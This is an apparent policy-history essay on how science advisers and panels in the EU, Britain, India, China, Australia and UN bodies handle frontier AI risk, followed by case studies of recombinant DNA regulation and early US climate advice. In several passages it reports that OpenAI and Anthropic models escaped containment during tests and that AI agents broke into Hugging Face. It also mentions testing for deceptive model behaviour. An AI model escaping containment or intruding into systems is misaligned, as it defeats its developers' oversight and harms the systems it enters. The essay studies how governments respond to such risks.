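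The councils were therefore discussing risk in general, and neither had frontier test results to share. On 1 April 2024, 18 days after the meeting, the two governments separately agreed that their AI safety institutes would develop tests together and exchange information about models. The letter is evidence that the councils supported cooperation, but it is very unlikely to have caused the agreement, because the governments had announced plans for such a partnership the previous November.

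### Europe's chief scientific advisers

The European Commission, the EU's executive, appoints a small Group of Chief Scientific Advisors instead of a single adviser. More than 100 academies help gather the group's evidence. As acatech's *We need a new European institute for AI in science* explains, the group normally answers questions from the commissioners. Like PCAST, it therefore depends on the questions it receives.

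The European advisers and PCAST also received very similar first questions about AI. In March 2024, a month before PCAST finished its report on AI in research, the European advisers delivered an opinion on how European scientists could adopt AI faster. Neither request covered the safety of the most capable models.

The group addressed safety directly in *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, a statement issued on 16 November 2026 with the Commission's ethics advisers, the Ethics Advice Mechanism. They argued that low-risk uses of AI could develop quickly, but that highly autonomous systems and decisions that would be hard to reverse needed stronger testing and human oversight. They also wanted Europe to evaluate models independently of the companies and foreign governments behind them, and to learn from near misses as well as accidents. They urged the Commission not to weaken its existing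 AI law.

The chief advisers' advice is clearer about loss of control than anything PCAST had published by then, and it came out while the Commission was already questioning OpenAI and Anthropic. But the advisers have no right to see test results, so their call for independent evaluation is in effect a request for evidence they lack. The Commission is also free to ignore their advice.

### A panel that can raise an alarm

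The EU's second body, a scientific panel, has more formal power. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, created it to help the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises developers of general-purpose models. The Commission chose the panel's members after an open call and announced them in June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the rules for the panel, which can have up to 60 members serving renewable two-year terms. No country may have more than three members, and at least four-fifths must come from the EU or its close partners, such as Norway. Members cannot work for an AI developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, so Mark Zuckerberg and Sergey Brin, who both sit on PCAST, would be ineligible. Panel members' declarations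 of interest are public, while PCAST members generally file theirs confidentially.

Complete separation from industry would be hard because some of the best testers learned their skills by working with developers. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, and Marius Hobbhahn, a founder of Apollo Research, which has tested OpenAI models for deceptive behaviour. Under the rule, the Commission judges which contracts matter. Excluding everyone with such experience would make the panel look more independent but leave it with less expertise.

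A member who wants to see a company's evidence has to go through several steps:

1. The Commission appoints the member as rapporteur, the person who leads a particular task.
2. A third of the panel, or 20 of the 60 members, approves the request.
3. The rapporteur shows that the task is impossible without the information and asks for no more than necessary.
4. The AI Office decides within two weeks whether the request is justified, taking trade secrets into account.
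5. If it agrees, the Commission can order the company to hand over the documents, and the rapporteur and two colleagues may read them on a secure system.

This is slow, and the AI Office can refuse at the fourth step. Even so, PCAST has no comparable route to a company's files.

The panel can also send a "qualified alert", a formal warning that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or belongs in the law's most dangerous category. Members may start work on an alert without being asked, but sending one requires a majority of members, or 31 votes if all 60 places are filled. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act, for example by demanding documents, testing the model itself or telling the developer to reduce the risk. In the most serious cases, the office can restrict the model or take it off the market.

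The AI Office still has considerable control. The two-week period begins only when the office considers the alert complete, and it can keep asking for more information. It must explain why it refuses a request for documents, but the regulation does not require it to give reasons when it closes an alert. The office also helps run the panel's secretariat. Another weakness is that the regulation provides pay only for tasks the AI Office has requested, so an expert who prepares an unrequested alert would apparently not be paid.

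The panel has already influenced one investigation without issuing an alert. It held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about loss of control, models that are hard to monitor and AI that improves itself. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the panel then supplied questions for the AI Office to put to OpenAI and Anthropic. The office asked the companies for every case in which a model had escaped containment, and asked whether the EU was affected and what they had changed since.

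The European request had a legal basis, unlike the White House task force's demand for incident reports, issued on the day of that special meeting. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026 and can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. Stanciuc wrote on 6 December that formal investigations could begin that month or in January (*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026). At that point, the Commission had only requested information and was studying the answers.

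Those powers may not cover the incidents, because the AI Act exempts research and the OpenAI and Anthropic models escaped during tests. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the companies might still have failed to properly assess the risks of their internal research, but legal experts doubted that the law extends that far. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) describes the dispute as the first test of the Commission's enforcement of the law. If the exemption applies, Europe's scientists could have a right to request evidence about models on the market but not about the experiments in which problems first appear.

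Critics in Europe also worry that the AI Office depends on what companies tell it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which three campaign groups, several researchers and two members of the European Parliament ask the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims about their computing power and test results. The analysis of Mythos in the same newsletter series recommended combining Britain's greater capacity for such checks with Europe's greater legal power.

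### India, China and Australia

Ajay Kumar Sood, India's Principal Scientific Adviser, has been more closely involved in drafting AI policy than McLean. He chaired the advisory group behind the country's first proposals on AI governance. In November 2025 he launched the IT ministry's India AI Governance Guidelines, which favour existing laws and voluntary measures over a new AI act. They also call for a high-level coordinating group, a committee of technical experts and a leading role for India's AI Safety Institute. In January 2026 Sood's office published a paper on building legal safeguards into the design of AI systems.

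India's institute works through a network of universities and other research bodies. Its early projects concerned subjects such as bias and deepfake detection, which researchers can study without access to unreleased frontier models. So although Sood has considerable influence over general policy, he apparently does not regularly receive test results from the leading American developers.

China's science ministry formed an expert committee on AI governance in 2019 under Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua University. In its first set of principles, the committee called for AI to be safe and controllable. In its 2021 ethical norms, it added that people should be able to stop an AI system at any time and that AI should always remain under human control. The White House adopted similar language about controllability only in 2026. The committee has no public role in checking whether a particular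 model follows its principles.

Other Chinese bodies assess AI systems. Since 2023, companies have had to complete a government security assessment before offering certain generative AI services to the public. This gives Chinese regulators compulsory access that their US and UK counterparts lack, but the assessments have concentrated on political and other forbidden content. A national standards committee also has a safety framework, revised in September 2025, that covers the danger of AI escaping human control. It is much less clear whether the government tests for that danger as thoroughly as it tests for banned speech.

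Australia's chief scientist played a smaller role but acted faster. In early 2023 the science minister asked for a quick briefing on generative AI, and Cathy Foley, then chief scientist, delivered it within weeks through the National Science and Technology Council. The briefing warned that a few large, mostly American companies controlled the resources needed to build the best models. OpenAI's slow disclosure of the Medicare breach in 2026 showed Australia a possible consequence of that control. Australia did not set up its own AI safety institute until that year.

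### The two international assessments

A small country cannot repeat all the tests that developers and the British institute have carried out, so its adviser needs a review of the results, such as the International AI Safety Report. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, which grew out of the Bletchley Park summit. The second edition, published on 3 February 2026, has more than 100 expert authors, about 200 pages and 1,451 references, according to techUK's *The release of the international AI safety report 2026* (2026). More than 30 countries and organisations backed the work.

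It summarises evidence and, by design, does not recommend policies. An adviser can use it to tell a minister what researchers agree on, but still has to work out what the government should do. McLean's office used it this way. The 2026 scenarios cite it for the claim that AI systems outperform experts with doctorates on some open-ended science questions.

The British government plays a large part in producing the International AI Safety Report. A copy of the front matter, listed as the UK government's *2026年国际人工智能安全报告* (2026), names nine secretariat staff at the AI Security Institute and five at Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal. This gives British testers an unusually good view of international research. When McLean's office cites the report, it is therefore relying partly on work that another British body organised.

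Some experts contribute to several of these efforts. Bengio reviewed a British government paper in 2023, chairs the international report and sits on the EU's scientific panel. Fredrik Heintz, a Swedish computer scientist, is listed in the report's front matter and also sits on the panel. This overlap helps advisers in different countries use the same terms and evidence, but it also means that agreement among the three bodies provides less confirmation than if they had worked separately.

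Timing limits the International AI Safety Report more than lack of expertise does. The February edition came out two months before Anthropic announced Mythos and five months before the break-in at Hugging Face. An adviser who relied on it that autumn would have missed the year's most important evidence on loss of control. Bengio's team had published two short updates between the first and second editions to keep the report current.

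The United States backed the first edition but not the second. That decision fits Kratsios's promise to resist global AI governance, and it makes it harder for officials in Washington to present the findings as accepted by the government. American advisers can still read the second edition, and its value doesn't depend on U.S. backing.

The United Nations has a second assessment, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which it created in 2025. It invited applications until the end of October that year, as eco's *News, Publications and Consultations from the Past Week* noted. The Secretary-General proposes the panel's 40 members, and the General Assembly appoints them. In February 2026 the Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel is supposed to summarize the policy-relevant evidence each year without prescribing policy.

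The panel's main audience is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum open to every member state. Organisers received 1,600 written contributions for the first dialogue, according to the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. The panel can therefore reach governments that had no part in the International AI Safety Report, and it can ask questions that matter more to poorer countries, such as who will have access to AI. It has no right to inspect models, and for technical evidence it must draw largely on the same published research as the report.

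Several governments want an international body that can do more than review papers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported in October that Finland and Norway had proposed one to monitor AI safety, and that 20 other countries had signed up with the EU's support. Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board for AI. Either body could help advisers whose countries have no testing institute, but only if developers or their host governments agreed to share results. Most of the leading developers are American, so without US cooperation a monitoring body would have the same trouble getting results that national advisers have now.

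| Body | Independence | Access to tests | Power to trigger action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's chief scientific adviser and science office | Civil servants; no legal right to publish | Through cooperation with the AI Security Institute | None; advises ministers |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | Part of government; publishes many of its results | Tests models itself, with companies' consent | None over companies; can write to the prime minister |
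| EU chief scientific advisers | Outside scientists chosen by the Commission; publish their advice | No special access | None |
| EU scientific panel | Cannot work for developers; publishes opinions, except for confidential matter | Can request company documents through the AI Office | A formal alert, which the AI Office must consider |
| India's Principal Scientific Adviser | Government appointee | No known access to unreleased frontier models | None directly; helps to shape national policy |
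| China's expert committee | Formed by the science ministry | No public role in testing | None; regulators act separately |
| Australia's chief scientist | Government appointee | No known access to unreleased frontier models | None |
| International AI Safety Report | Outside experts; secretariat partly in the British government | Mostly published research | None; makes no recommendations |
| UN scientific panel | Appointed by the General Assembly | Mostly published research | None; reports to a UN forum |

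## Recombinant DNA, 1973 to 1986

Most advice on frontier AI is too recent for anyone to know whether it will last. Policy on recombinant DNA (rDNA), which scientists make by joining DNA from different organisms, has a fifty-year record. Scientists and the agency that funded them wrote the first safety rules while the White House had no science office. OSTP became involved late, but its 1986 plan for dividing the regulation of biotechnology among existing agencies was still in use three decades later.

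### A pause that scientists chose

By the early 1970s, biologists could cut DNA with enzymes, join a piece to DNA from another species and put the result into a bacterium, which copied the combined DNA each time it divided. This gave them many copies of a gene to study and a possible way to make medicines such as human insulin. They mostly used *E. coli*, a species that also lives in the human gut and swaps genes with other bacteria. Scientists feared that an altered strain might escape and spread antibiotic resistance, a toxin or genes from a cancer-causing virus.

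The Stanford biochemist Paul Berg faced this worry in 1971, when he planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus suspected of causing cancer, into *E. coli*. In *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, Cobb (2025) recounts that a colleague, Robert Pollack, telephoned to ask why. Berg dismissed the objection at first but dropped the experiment a few months later.

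In June 1973, about two weeks before Nixon's closure of the White House science office took effect, scientists at a conference in New Hampshire voted to report a possible hazard in their research. The conference's co-chairs, Singer and Soll (1973), wrote to the National Academy of Sciences, a private body that advises the government. They warned that some hybrid molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public, and asked the Academy to set up a committee to study the problem.

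Berg led that committee, which published a letter in *Science* on 26 July 1974. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), the eleven signatories asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and the other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, whose work had made the technique practical, both signed. Scientists everywhere observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

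In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, to decide whether to end the voluntary moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments. Some lawyers and 16 journalists also attended. Most of the scientists agreed that research should resume, with precautions that matched the estimated risk of each experiment. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) describes four levels of risk. The lowest level required little more than laboratory coats, disinfectant and a ban on eating at the bench, while the highest required airlocks and showers. The statement also recommends postponing a few experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous germs.

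### NIH turns the agreement into rules

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976. They were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, according to the abstract of NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. They rated the laboratory from P1 to P4 and the bacteria from EK1 to EK3:

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
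| P1 | Standard good practice in microbiology |
| P2 | A few extra precautions, such as not creating airborne droplets |
| P3 | Lower air pressure inside the laboratory, so that air leaks in rather than out |
| P4 | Airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on leaving |
| EK1 | A standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* that is unlikely to settle in the human gut |
| EK2 | A weakened strain, of which about one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory |
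| EK3 | An EK2 strain that has also passed safety tests in animals |

Weaker bacteria could make up for a less secure room. For example, a scientist cloning random pieces of monkey DNA could use either a P3 laboratory with EK3 bacteria or a P4 laboratory with EK2 bacteria.

The guidelines were not law, and at first they applied only to research that NIH supported. Other federal agencies soon adopted them for their own grantees, and an agency could enforce them through its funding (Congressional Research Service, 1982). The guidelines covered most of the field because NIH paid for the vast majority of rDNA projects. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that an agency should not regulate the research it pays for, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*.

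NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, felt that he had little time. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, he recalls that the Asilomar agreements were "losing their hold on the scientists" and that several towns were threatening to act alone. He therefore issued the guidelines before finishing the environmental impact statement that federal law required, and environmentalists sued.

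Because NIH prepared the guidelines in haste, they included no procedure for revision, and few of the people who wrote them were experts on infection. The guidelines needed revising within six months, but the revised version took effect only in January 1979. It exempted many experiments that scientists by then judged harmless, and it included a procedure for further changes. This experience partly supports Kratsios's argument that governments find fixed thresholds hard to change. But NIH did eventually change its thresholds, and it might have done so much sooner if it had planned for revision from the start.

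Compliance also depended on scientists' honesty. In 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned an insulin gene using a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the clones and started again, but NIH heard about the experiment from a journalist.

### The White House joins late

The NIH guidelines came three years after the 1973 warning, and OSTP existed for only the last six weeks of that period. Berg's committee had sent its request for federal action to the director of NIH. Guyford Stever was then advising the president while running the National Science Foundation, which helped pay for the Asilomar meeting, but there is no sign that he shaped the meeting's conclusions.

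The White House was slow to respond even when NIH asked for help. In May 1976, Fredrickson and his staff urged their department's secretary to have President Ford bring the relevant agencies together. The secretary agreed, "but no words emanated from the White House", Fredrickson writes. In July, Senators Edward Kennedy and Jacob Javits asked Ford to extend the guidelines to all research, public and private. Ford's letters to the agencies went out in September. Stever had become OSTP's first director in August and may have helped, but Fredrickson never mentions OSTP in his history.

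The resulting interagency committee first met on 4 November 1976, chaired by Fredrickson rather than the science adviser. Its lawyers closely examined four laws, including those on workplace safety and toxic substances. In *Summary Statement*, Fredrickson (1977) told the Senate that they had found no law or combination of laws that clearly covered all rDNA work. On 15 March 1977, the committee proposed a new law under which the health department would license laboratories and register their projects.

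Kennedy introduced a bill based on these proposals on 1 April. One week later, the Senate was still holding a confirmation hearing for Frank Press, President Carter's choice to run OSTP (*New science adviser faces variety of problems*, a report in a chemistry magazine). Press therefore took office after the main proposals had been written. In June, Physics Today's *Frank Press outlines tasks as President's science advisor* reported that he and OSTP did not yet have a stable relationship with the White House.

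Press supported legislation, telling a Senate hearing in November 1977 that the administration's bill was a good answer, but Kennedy had already rewritten much of it. Scientists lobbied hard against the stronger versions, which included heavy penalties. *The Recombinant DNA Act*, by a House staff member, Zimmerman, then described a compromise that would have extended the safety requirements to all laboratories for two years. Congress passed none of the dozen or so bills, including this one. Its members disagreed about how far to trust scientists, and interest faded as the research continued without an accident.

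OSTP had some influence on a different question, the ethics of genetic engineering in humans, but it led to a study rather than a rule. Jewish, Catholic and Protestant organisations wrote to Carter about the issue in July 1980. A presidential ethics commission took it up at the science adviser's urging and published *Splicing Life* (1982).

### The Coordinated Framework of 1986

By the mid-1980s, companies wanted to sell engineered drugs and release engineered microbes on farms, and NIH's laboratory rules did not settle who should approve these products. In spring 1984, a White House Cabinet council formed a working group on the problem. OSTP published a proposal that December and the final version in June 1986. President Reagan approved it, although OSTP had no Senate-confirmed director at the time.

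OSTP's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986) divided products among agencies mainly by use rather than by how they were made. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulated drugs, medical devices and most foods. The Department of Agriculture regulated plants, farm animals and animal vaccines. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulated microbial pesticides and many other microbes. Where responsibilities overlapped, the framework usually named a lead agency. For example, a company with a bacterium that killed insects on potato plants would apply to the EPA, and the Department of Agriculture would join the review if the bacterium could also harm plants.

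The 1977 committee had concluded that existing laws were not enough, but OSTP now concluded that they mostly were. One reason is that OSTP had a smaller problem to solve, since its framework dealt largely with products on their way to market, while the committee had wanted to reach every private laboratory. There had also been ten years of reassuring experience, and the Reagan administration disliked new regulation.

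The framework lasted partly because its legal force came from drug and pesticide laws, which would remain even if a president withdrew the OSTP document. By contrast, the reporting duty President Biden placed on AI developers ended with his executive order. The agencies also had little reason to resist the framework, because they had written their own sections and kept their existing powers. Companies learned where to apply, and the White House (1986) promoted the framework as "a measure of regulatory certainty for industry".

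Later presidents revised the Coordinated Framework instead of replacing it. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell's *White House Releases Proposed Update to the Coordinated Framework* (2016) notes an update in 1992 and describes another that the White House ordered in 2015. *Building on 30 Years of Experience to Prepare for the Future* (Barbero, Boling and colleagues, 2016) presents the later update as part of a continuing effort to modernise the system.

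The framework may have lasted because its three agencies found an awkward division of work easier to keep than to change, so its long life does not prove that it was good. Fogleman (1987), in *Regulating Science*, thought its most serious flaw was the assumption that companies could release some engineered microbes without a detailed review if the microbes came from harmless and closely related sources. The framework's coordinating committee was also weak. Hoffmann (1989) points out that it could only advise, whereas the board originally proposed would have had powers to supervise and review.

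The White House science office does poorly on the four questions about influence in the 1970s. NIH had the evidence, other people wrote the proposals that Press supported, and Congress did not pass them. In 1986, OSTP drew on the agencies' experience and produced a chart of who was responsible for what. Reagan approved it, the agencies followed it, and it lasted. The agencies already had the legal powers, so OSTP's contribution was to help settle who would use them. This was still useful because Fogleman thought the president's approval might bind agencies to the division of work.

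### Who was missing from Asilomar

Historians have criticised the organisers of the Asilomar meeting for leaving out biological warfare. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, said at the start that rDNA was possibly "the most potent technology for biological warfare" and that the meeting would not deal with the subject. According to Cobb, one working group wanted the final statement to call for a treaty against military use. Berg and Baltimore resisted, and the participants approved a vaguer sentence about experiments that nobody should do with the containment then available. Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who had helped persuade Nixon to abandon biological weapons, was not there.

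The Soviet Union had already begun a secret programme to make weapons with rDNA. It had signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons and came into force one month after the Asilomar meeting, but the treaty did not stop the programme. A stronger statement from Asilomar probably would not have stopped it either. The omission mattered more for the rules that followed, which treated rDNA as a danger from accidents and did little about deliberate misuse.

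The public was also missing. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, wrote to the participants that decisions about this research "cannot be made without public participation". *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how the argument moved to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory. In the summer of 1976, the city council halted rDNA work for three months and appointed a review board that included clerical workers, doctors and a former mayor. The board let the research go ahead under rules somewhat stricter than NIH's.

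These rules did not drive the industry away. Scheffler argues that biotechnology companies came to value the rules because they made public opposition, and therefore investment, easier to predict. By 2024, ninety communities around Boston had their own rules, and the area had the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world.

About 300 people returned to Asilomar in February 2025 for its fiftieth anniversary. The organisers invited many young researchers, and the programme covered AI's use in biology. This time the participants also discussed biological warfare, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. They did not reach a consensus, but groups of at least 30 participants signed separate appeals. Rice University archived 27 of these, according to its announcement, *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of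 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*.

Opinions of the original meeting still differ. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, call the process it started "a remarkable success story", but accept that scientists had greatly overstated the danger. An interviewee told Michigan Public (2025) that researchers should not alone decide how science moves forward. He found it hard to imagine a repeat of the 1975 meeting, because the tools had become cheap and widespread, and he thought the stakes were "a lot higher today". GMWatch, which campaigns against genetically modified crops, was less impressed by the anniversary and quoted a scientist there who did not "want to be governed".

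### Could the same approach control AI?

Early recombinant DNA research was easier to control than frontier AI because few laboratories did it, the government paid for most of it, and leading scientists were willing to pause. The number of laboratories matters least of the three, since only a few companies train frontier models.

Funding matters much more. NIH could stop paying a scientist who broke its rules, but companies such as Google and OpenAI do not need federal grants to train models. The government can refuse to buy from an AI company, as President Trump threatened to do in some cases in his June 2026 memorandum on national security, but these companies have many other customers.

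Money also affects people's willingness to pause research. Cohen, Boyer and their colleagues delayed some of their own experiments for seven months, which may have lost them discoveries but not a company's revenue. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, and according to Scheffler, commercial work soon made up at least 95 per cent of rDNA use. Anyone requesting a pause in 1980 would have had to persuade investors as well as professors.

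Even in biology, the NIH system was weakest with companies. Imperiale and Casadevall write that private companies followed the guidelines voluntarily, while the National Library of Medicine credits their compliance to pressure from the FDA and other regulators. Either way, a company that took no federal money had no grant to lose by ignoring NIH, and OSTP's later rules for buyers of synthetic DNA had the same gap.

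The dangers differ too. NIH could require bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory, but a developer has no equally reliable way to weaken a model once anyone can download it. Biologists could also relax their rules as they learned more, because they kept working with similar bacteria, whereas the next AI model may be much more capable than the last.

The 1986 framework is a closer precedent for current AI policy than Asilomar, because Kratsios also wants existing agencies to divide responsibility for a technology according to its use. This division worked fairly well for biotechnology because a drug or a pesticide has a definite purpose, which a general-purpose AI model lacks.

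The framework also relied on laws that, as Fogleman observed, Congress had designed for finished products rather than research. That could be a serious gap for AI, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were still being tested.

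## Climate change, 1965 to 1990

White House science advisers studied climate change long before most politicians did. PSAC warned President Johnson about carbon dioxide in 1965, and OSTP's director warned President Carter in 1977. Their main estimates were about right. Yet by 1990 the United States still had no law to limit the emissions responsible for the warming, only one to organise climate research.

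### What PSAC told Johnson

Burning coal, oil and gas releases carbon dioxide, which lets sunlight through but absorbs some of the heat rising from the ground, so adding more of it should warm the air near the surface. Scientists had suggested this by about 1900, but until the late 1950s nobody had measured the gas accurately enough to show how fast it was increasing.

In July 1965 President Johnson's science adviser, Donald Hornig, told a White House aide that a pollution study by the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) would cover the "greenhouse effect", according to DeSmog (2024), a climate news site. The oceanographer Roger Revelle chaired a group of five on the subject, which included Charles David Keeling, who ran the best carbon dioxide measurements in the world. PSAC published their work that November as an appendix to *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment* (1965),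 alongside reports on sewers, pesticides and farm waste.

Keeling and his colleagues had taken about 15,000 measurements on a Hawaiian mountain and at the South Pole, far from any factory. These showed that carbon dioxide in the air had risen by 1.36 per cent between 1958 and 1963. Revelle's group compared this rise with world fuel production and found that about half of the carbon dioxide from burning fuel stayed in the air. Tree rings also pointed to fossil fuels, which are so old that they contain no radioactive carbon-14. Burning them lowers the share of carbon-14 in the air, and recent tree rings had less of it than older ones.

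To look ahead, the group assumed several growth rates for fuel use and supposed that half of the gas would again stay in the air. This gave a rise of 14 to 30 per cent by 2000. For its climate calculations, the group used 25 per cent, based on a United Nations estimate of energy demand. How good that forecast was depends on the starting point:

| Starting point | Forecast rise by 2000 | Measured rise by 2000 |
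|---|---|---|
| Nineteenth century | 25% | About 32% |
| 1960 | About 17% (implied) | About 17% |

The history site Bunk measures the rise from the nineteenth-century starting point and notes that it reached 25 per cent in 1988, twelve years earlier than forecast. Most of that error came from the group's estimate that carbon dioxide had risen by about 7 per cent before 1960, when the true figure was nearer 13 per cent. Its forecast for the following forty years was almost exact. The Bay Planning Coalition's *LBJ and Roger Revelle 1965 Special Message* (2015) gives the measured rise as 15.5 per cent, apparently because it starts from 1965.

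The group was much less sure about temperature. It calculated that a 25 per cent rise in carbon dioxide could warm the surface by between 0.6°C and 4°C. The amount depended on how much extra water vapour the warmer air would hold, since water vapour also traps heat. The group thought these figures were probably too high. The temperature record did not resolve the uncertainty, because the world had cooled slightly between 1940 and 1960 while carbon dioxide kept rising.

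Revelle's group wanted several more decades of measurements and more study of how oceans and plants absorb carbon dioxide. It also wanted research into cooling the planet deliberately, for example by spreading floating reflective particles over the sea. It estimated that spending about $500 million a year might change the Earth's reflectivity by 1 per cent. The group did not suggest burning less fuel anywhere in the appendix. PSAC did warn of climate changes "not controllable through local or even national efforts", a passage quoted in Physics Today's *Climate science 50 years later*.

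### Press writes to Carter

Nixon closed the White House science office and Congress created OSTP before a science adviser warned another president about climate change. In 1977 Revelle led another panel, this time for the National Academy of Sciences. Its report, the National Research Council's *Energy and Climate*, presented a choice between continuing to rely on fossil fuels and replacing them within about 50 years. The panel warned that temperatures could rise by as much as 6°C over the next century or two, and recommended extensive further study (Bennett, 1977, *NAS panel is concerned over atmospheric CO2 buildup*). Early outlines included a chapter on policy, but the published report did not, according to *A History of Unsustainability* (Loetscher, 2022), a doctoral thesis that draws on OSTP's archives.

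OSTP's director, Frank Press, wrote to Carter on 7 July 1977, shortly before the Academy released its report. In *Release of Fossil CO2 and the Possibility of a Catastrophic Climate Change* (Press, 1977), he warned that carbon dioxide might reach 1.5 to 2 times its pre-industrial level within 60 years, warming the world by 0.5 to 5°C and possibly causing large-scale crop failures. He said delay was dangerous because the effects might become clear only after 2000, replacing fossil fuels would take a long time, and the gas would stay in the air for about a thousand years.

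After this alarming description, Press made fairly mild requests:

- take carbon dioxide into account in long-term energy planning
- be ready to use more nuclear power
- pay for basic research into solar power and other renewable energy
- let OSTP work with other agencies on energy research that responded to the danger

He was already helping to plan a national climate research programme. He told Carter that the state of knowledge "does not justify emergency action" to limit fossil fuels in the near term.

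Carter saw the memorandum, along with a note from James Schlesinger, his energy adviser and later the first Energy Secretary. Schlesinger thought the policy implications were "too uncertain to warrant Presidential involvement", according to a Guardian article republished as Deceleration's *1977 White House climate memo*. Carter also faced a more immediate energy problem, the country's heavy dependence on imported oil. His domestic policy adviser, Stuart Eizenstat, described a conflict between saving energy and producing more oil at home, according to CleanTechnica's *The 1977 Climate Memo That Could Have Changed The Course Of History* (2022).

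Black, a scientist at the oil company Exxon, gave its management committee a similar warning in July 1977. He mentioned the briefing in a letter, *The Greenhouse Effect* (Black, 1978).

Press did get a research programme. Congress passed the National Climate Program Act in 1978. Its sponsors had wanted practical help, such as forecasts for farmers and local planners, but Press doubted that the science was good enough and steered the law towards research. The Energy Department started a programme on carbon dioxide the same year.

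### The Charney study

In 1979 Press asked the Academy to check how reliable the predictions were. Jule Charney, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led nine scientists who met for five days that July in Woods Hole, Massachusetts. They considered only how the climate would respond if carbon dioxide doubled. They left aside how much fuel people would burn, which they did not feel competent to predict.

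The National Research Council's *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979) compared results from existing models, mainly three-dimensional ones, rather than building a new model. A three-dimensional model divides the atmosphere into boxes and calculates how heat, air and moisture move between them. The more realistic ones predicted that doubling carbon dioxide would cause 2 to 3.5°C of warming. Charney's group then looked for anything the models had missed that might cancel the warming, such as extra low cloud that would reflect sunlight, but found nothing strong enough. It estimated that a doubling would cause about 3°C of warming, with a probable error of 1.5°C either way.

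That estimate has held up well. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for the world's governments, adopted the range of 1.5 to 4.5°C in its first report in 1990, according to Sousounis (2020). Its latest full assessment of the physical science, from 2021, also gives a best estimate of 3°C, with a narrower likely range of 2.5 to 4°C.

Later measurements also fit the study. In the 40 years after it, carbon dioxide rose by about 21 per cent and the world warmed by about 0.66°C, according to Monash Lens' *Forty years ago, scientists predicted climate change*. If every doubling of carbon dioxide adds the same amount of warming, that is about 2.4°C per doubling. This check is rough because other pollutants also affect temperature and the oceans have not yet fully warmed in response.

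Charney's group thought the oceans might absorb enough heat to delay the warming by decades. People might therefore see no clear sign of it until a substantial change was already unavoidable. Verner Suomi, who chaired the Academy's climate board, concluded in his foreword that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late."

### From warning to more research

OSTP asked the Academy for a follow-up to the Charney study before that study was public. A small panel led by the economist Thomas Schelling examined the social and economic effects of climate change and reported in April 1980. The panel expected change to come gradually, leaving time to adapt, and wanted research to proceed "with as low a political profile as possible".

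Loetscher argues that OSTP used the follow-up to head off calls for action, and cites a memo in which an OSTP official called the panel "our proposed group". The memo is good evidence that OSTP helped choose the members, but weaker evidence of why. Charney's group had not studied when the effects would arrive or what they would cost, so the follow-up had real questions to answer. In the historian Gabriel Henderson's milder explanation, Press and many leading scientists favoured restraint to avoid a public panic while experts worked on the problem.

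During the fuel shortages of July 1979, however, Carter proposed a large programme to make synthetic fuels from coal and shale, which release more carbon dioxide than ordinary oil. That November Press, who had earlier warned Carter about fossil fuels, sent him ideas for increasing oil and gas supplies, including drilling farther offshore and encouraging other countries to invest in synthetic fuels.

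The most definite advice came from a different White House office, the Council on Environmental Quality. In January 1981, after President Carter had lost the election, it recommended keeping carbon dioxide no more than 50 per cent above its pre-industrial level, or about 420 parts per million. The concentration is now about 425, according to Bunk.

Ronald Reagan's team considered abolishing the post of science adviser. It kept the post but planned to halve OSTP's staff, and it cut the environmental council's budget from $2.5 million in 1981 to $700,000 in 1984. The Energy Department's carbon dioxide programme closed abruptly in mid-1981, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Climate Change in the 70s*. Before George Keyworth became science adviser that year, he wrote that Reagan needed "a scientific advisor rather than an advocate for science".

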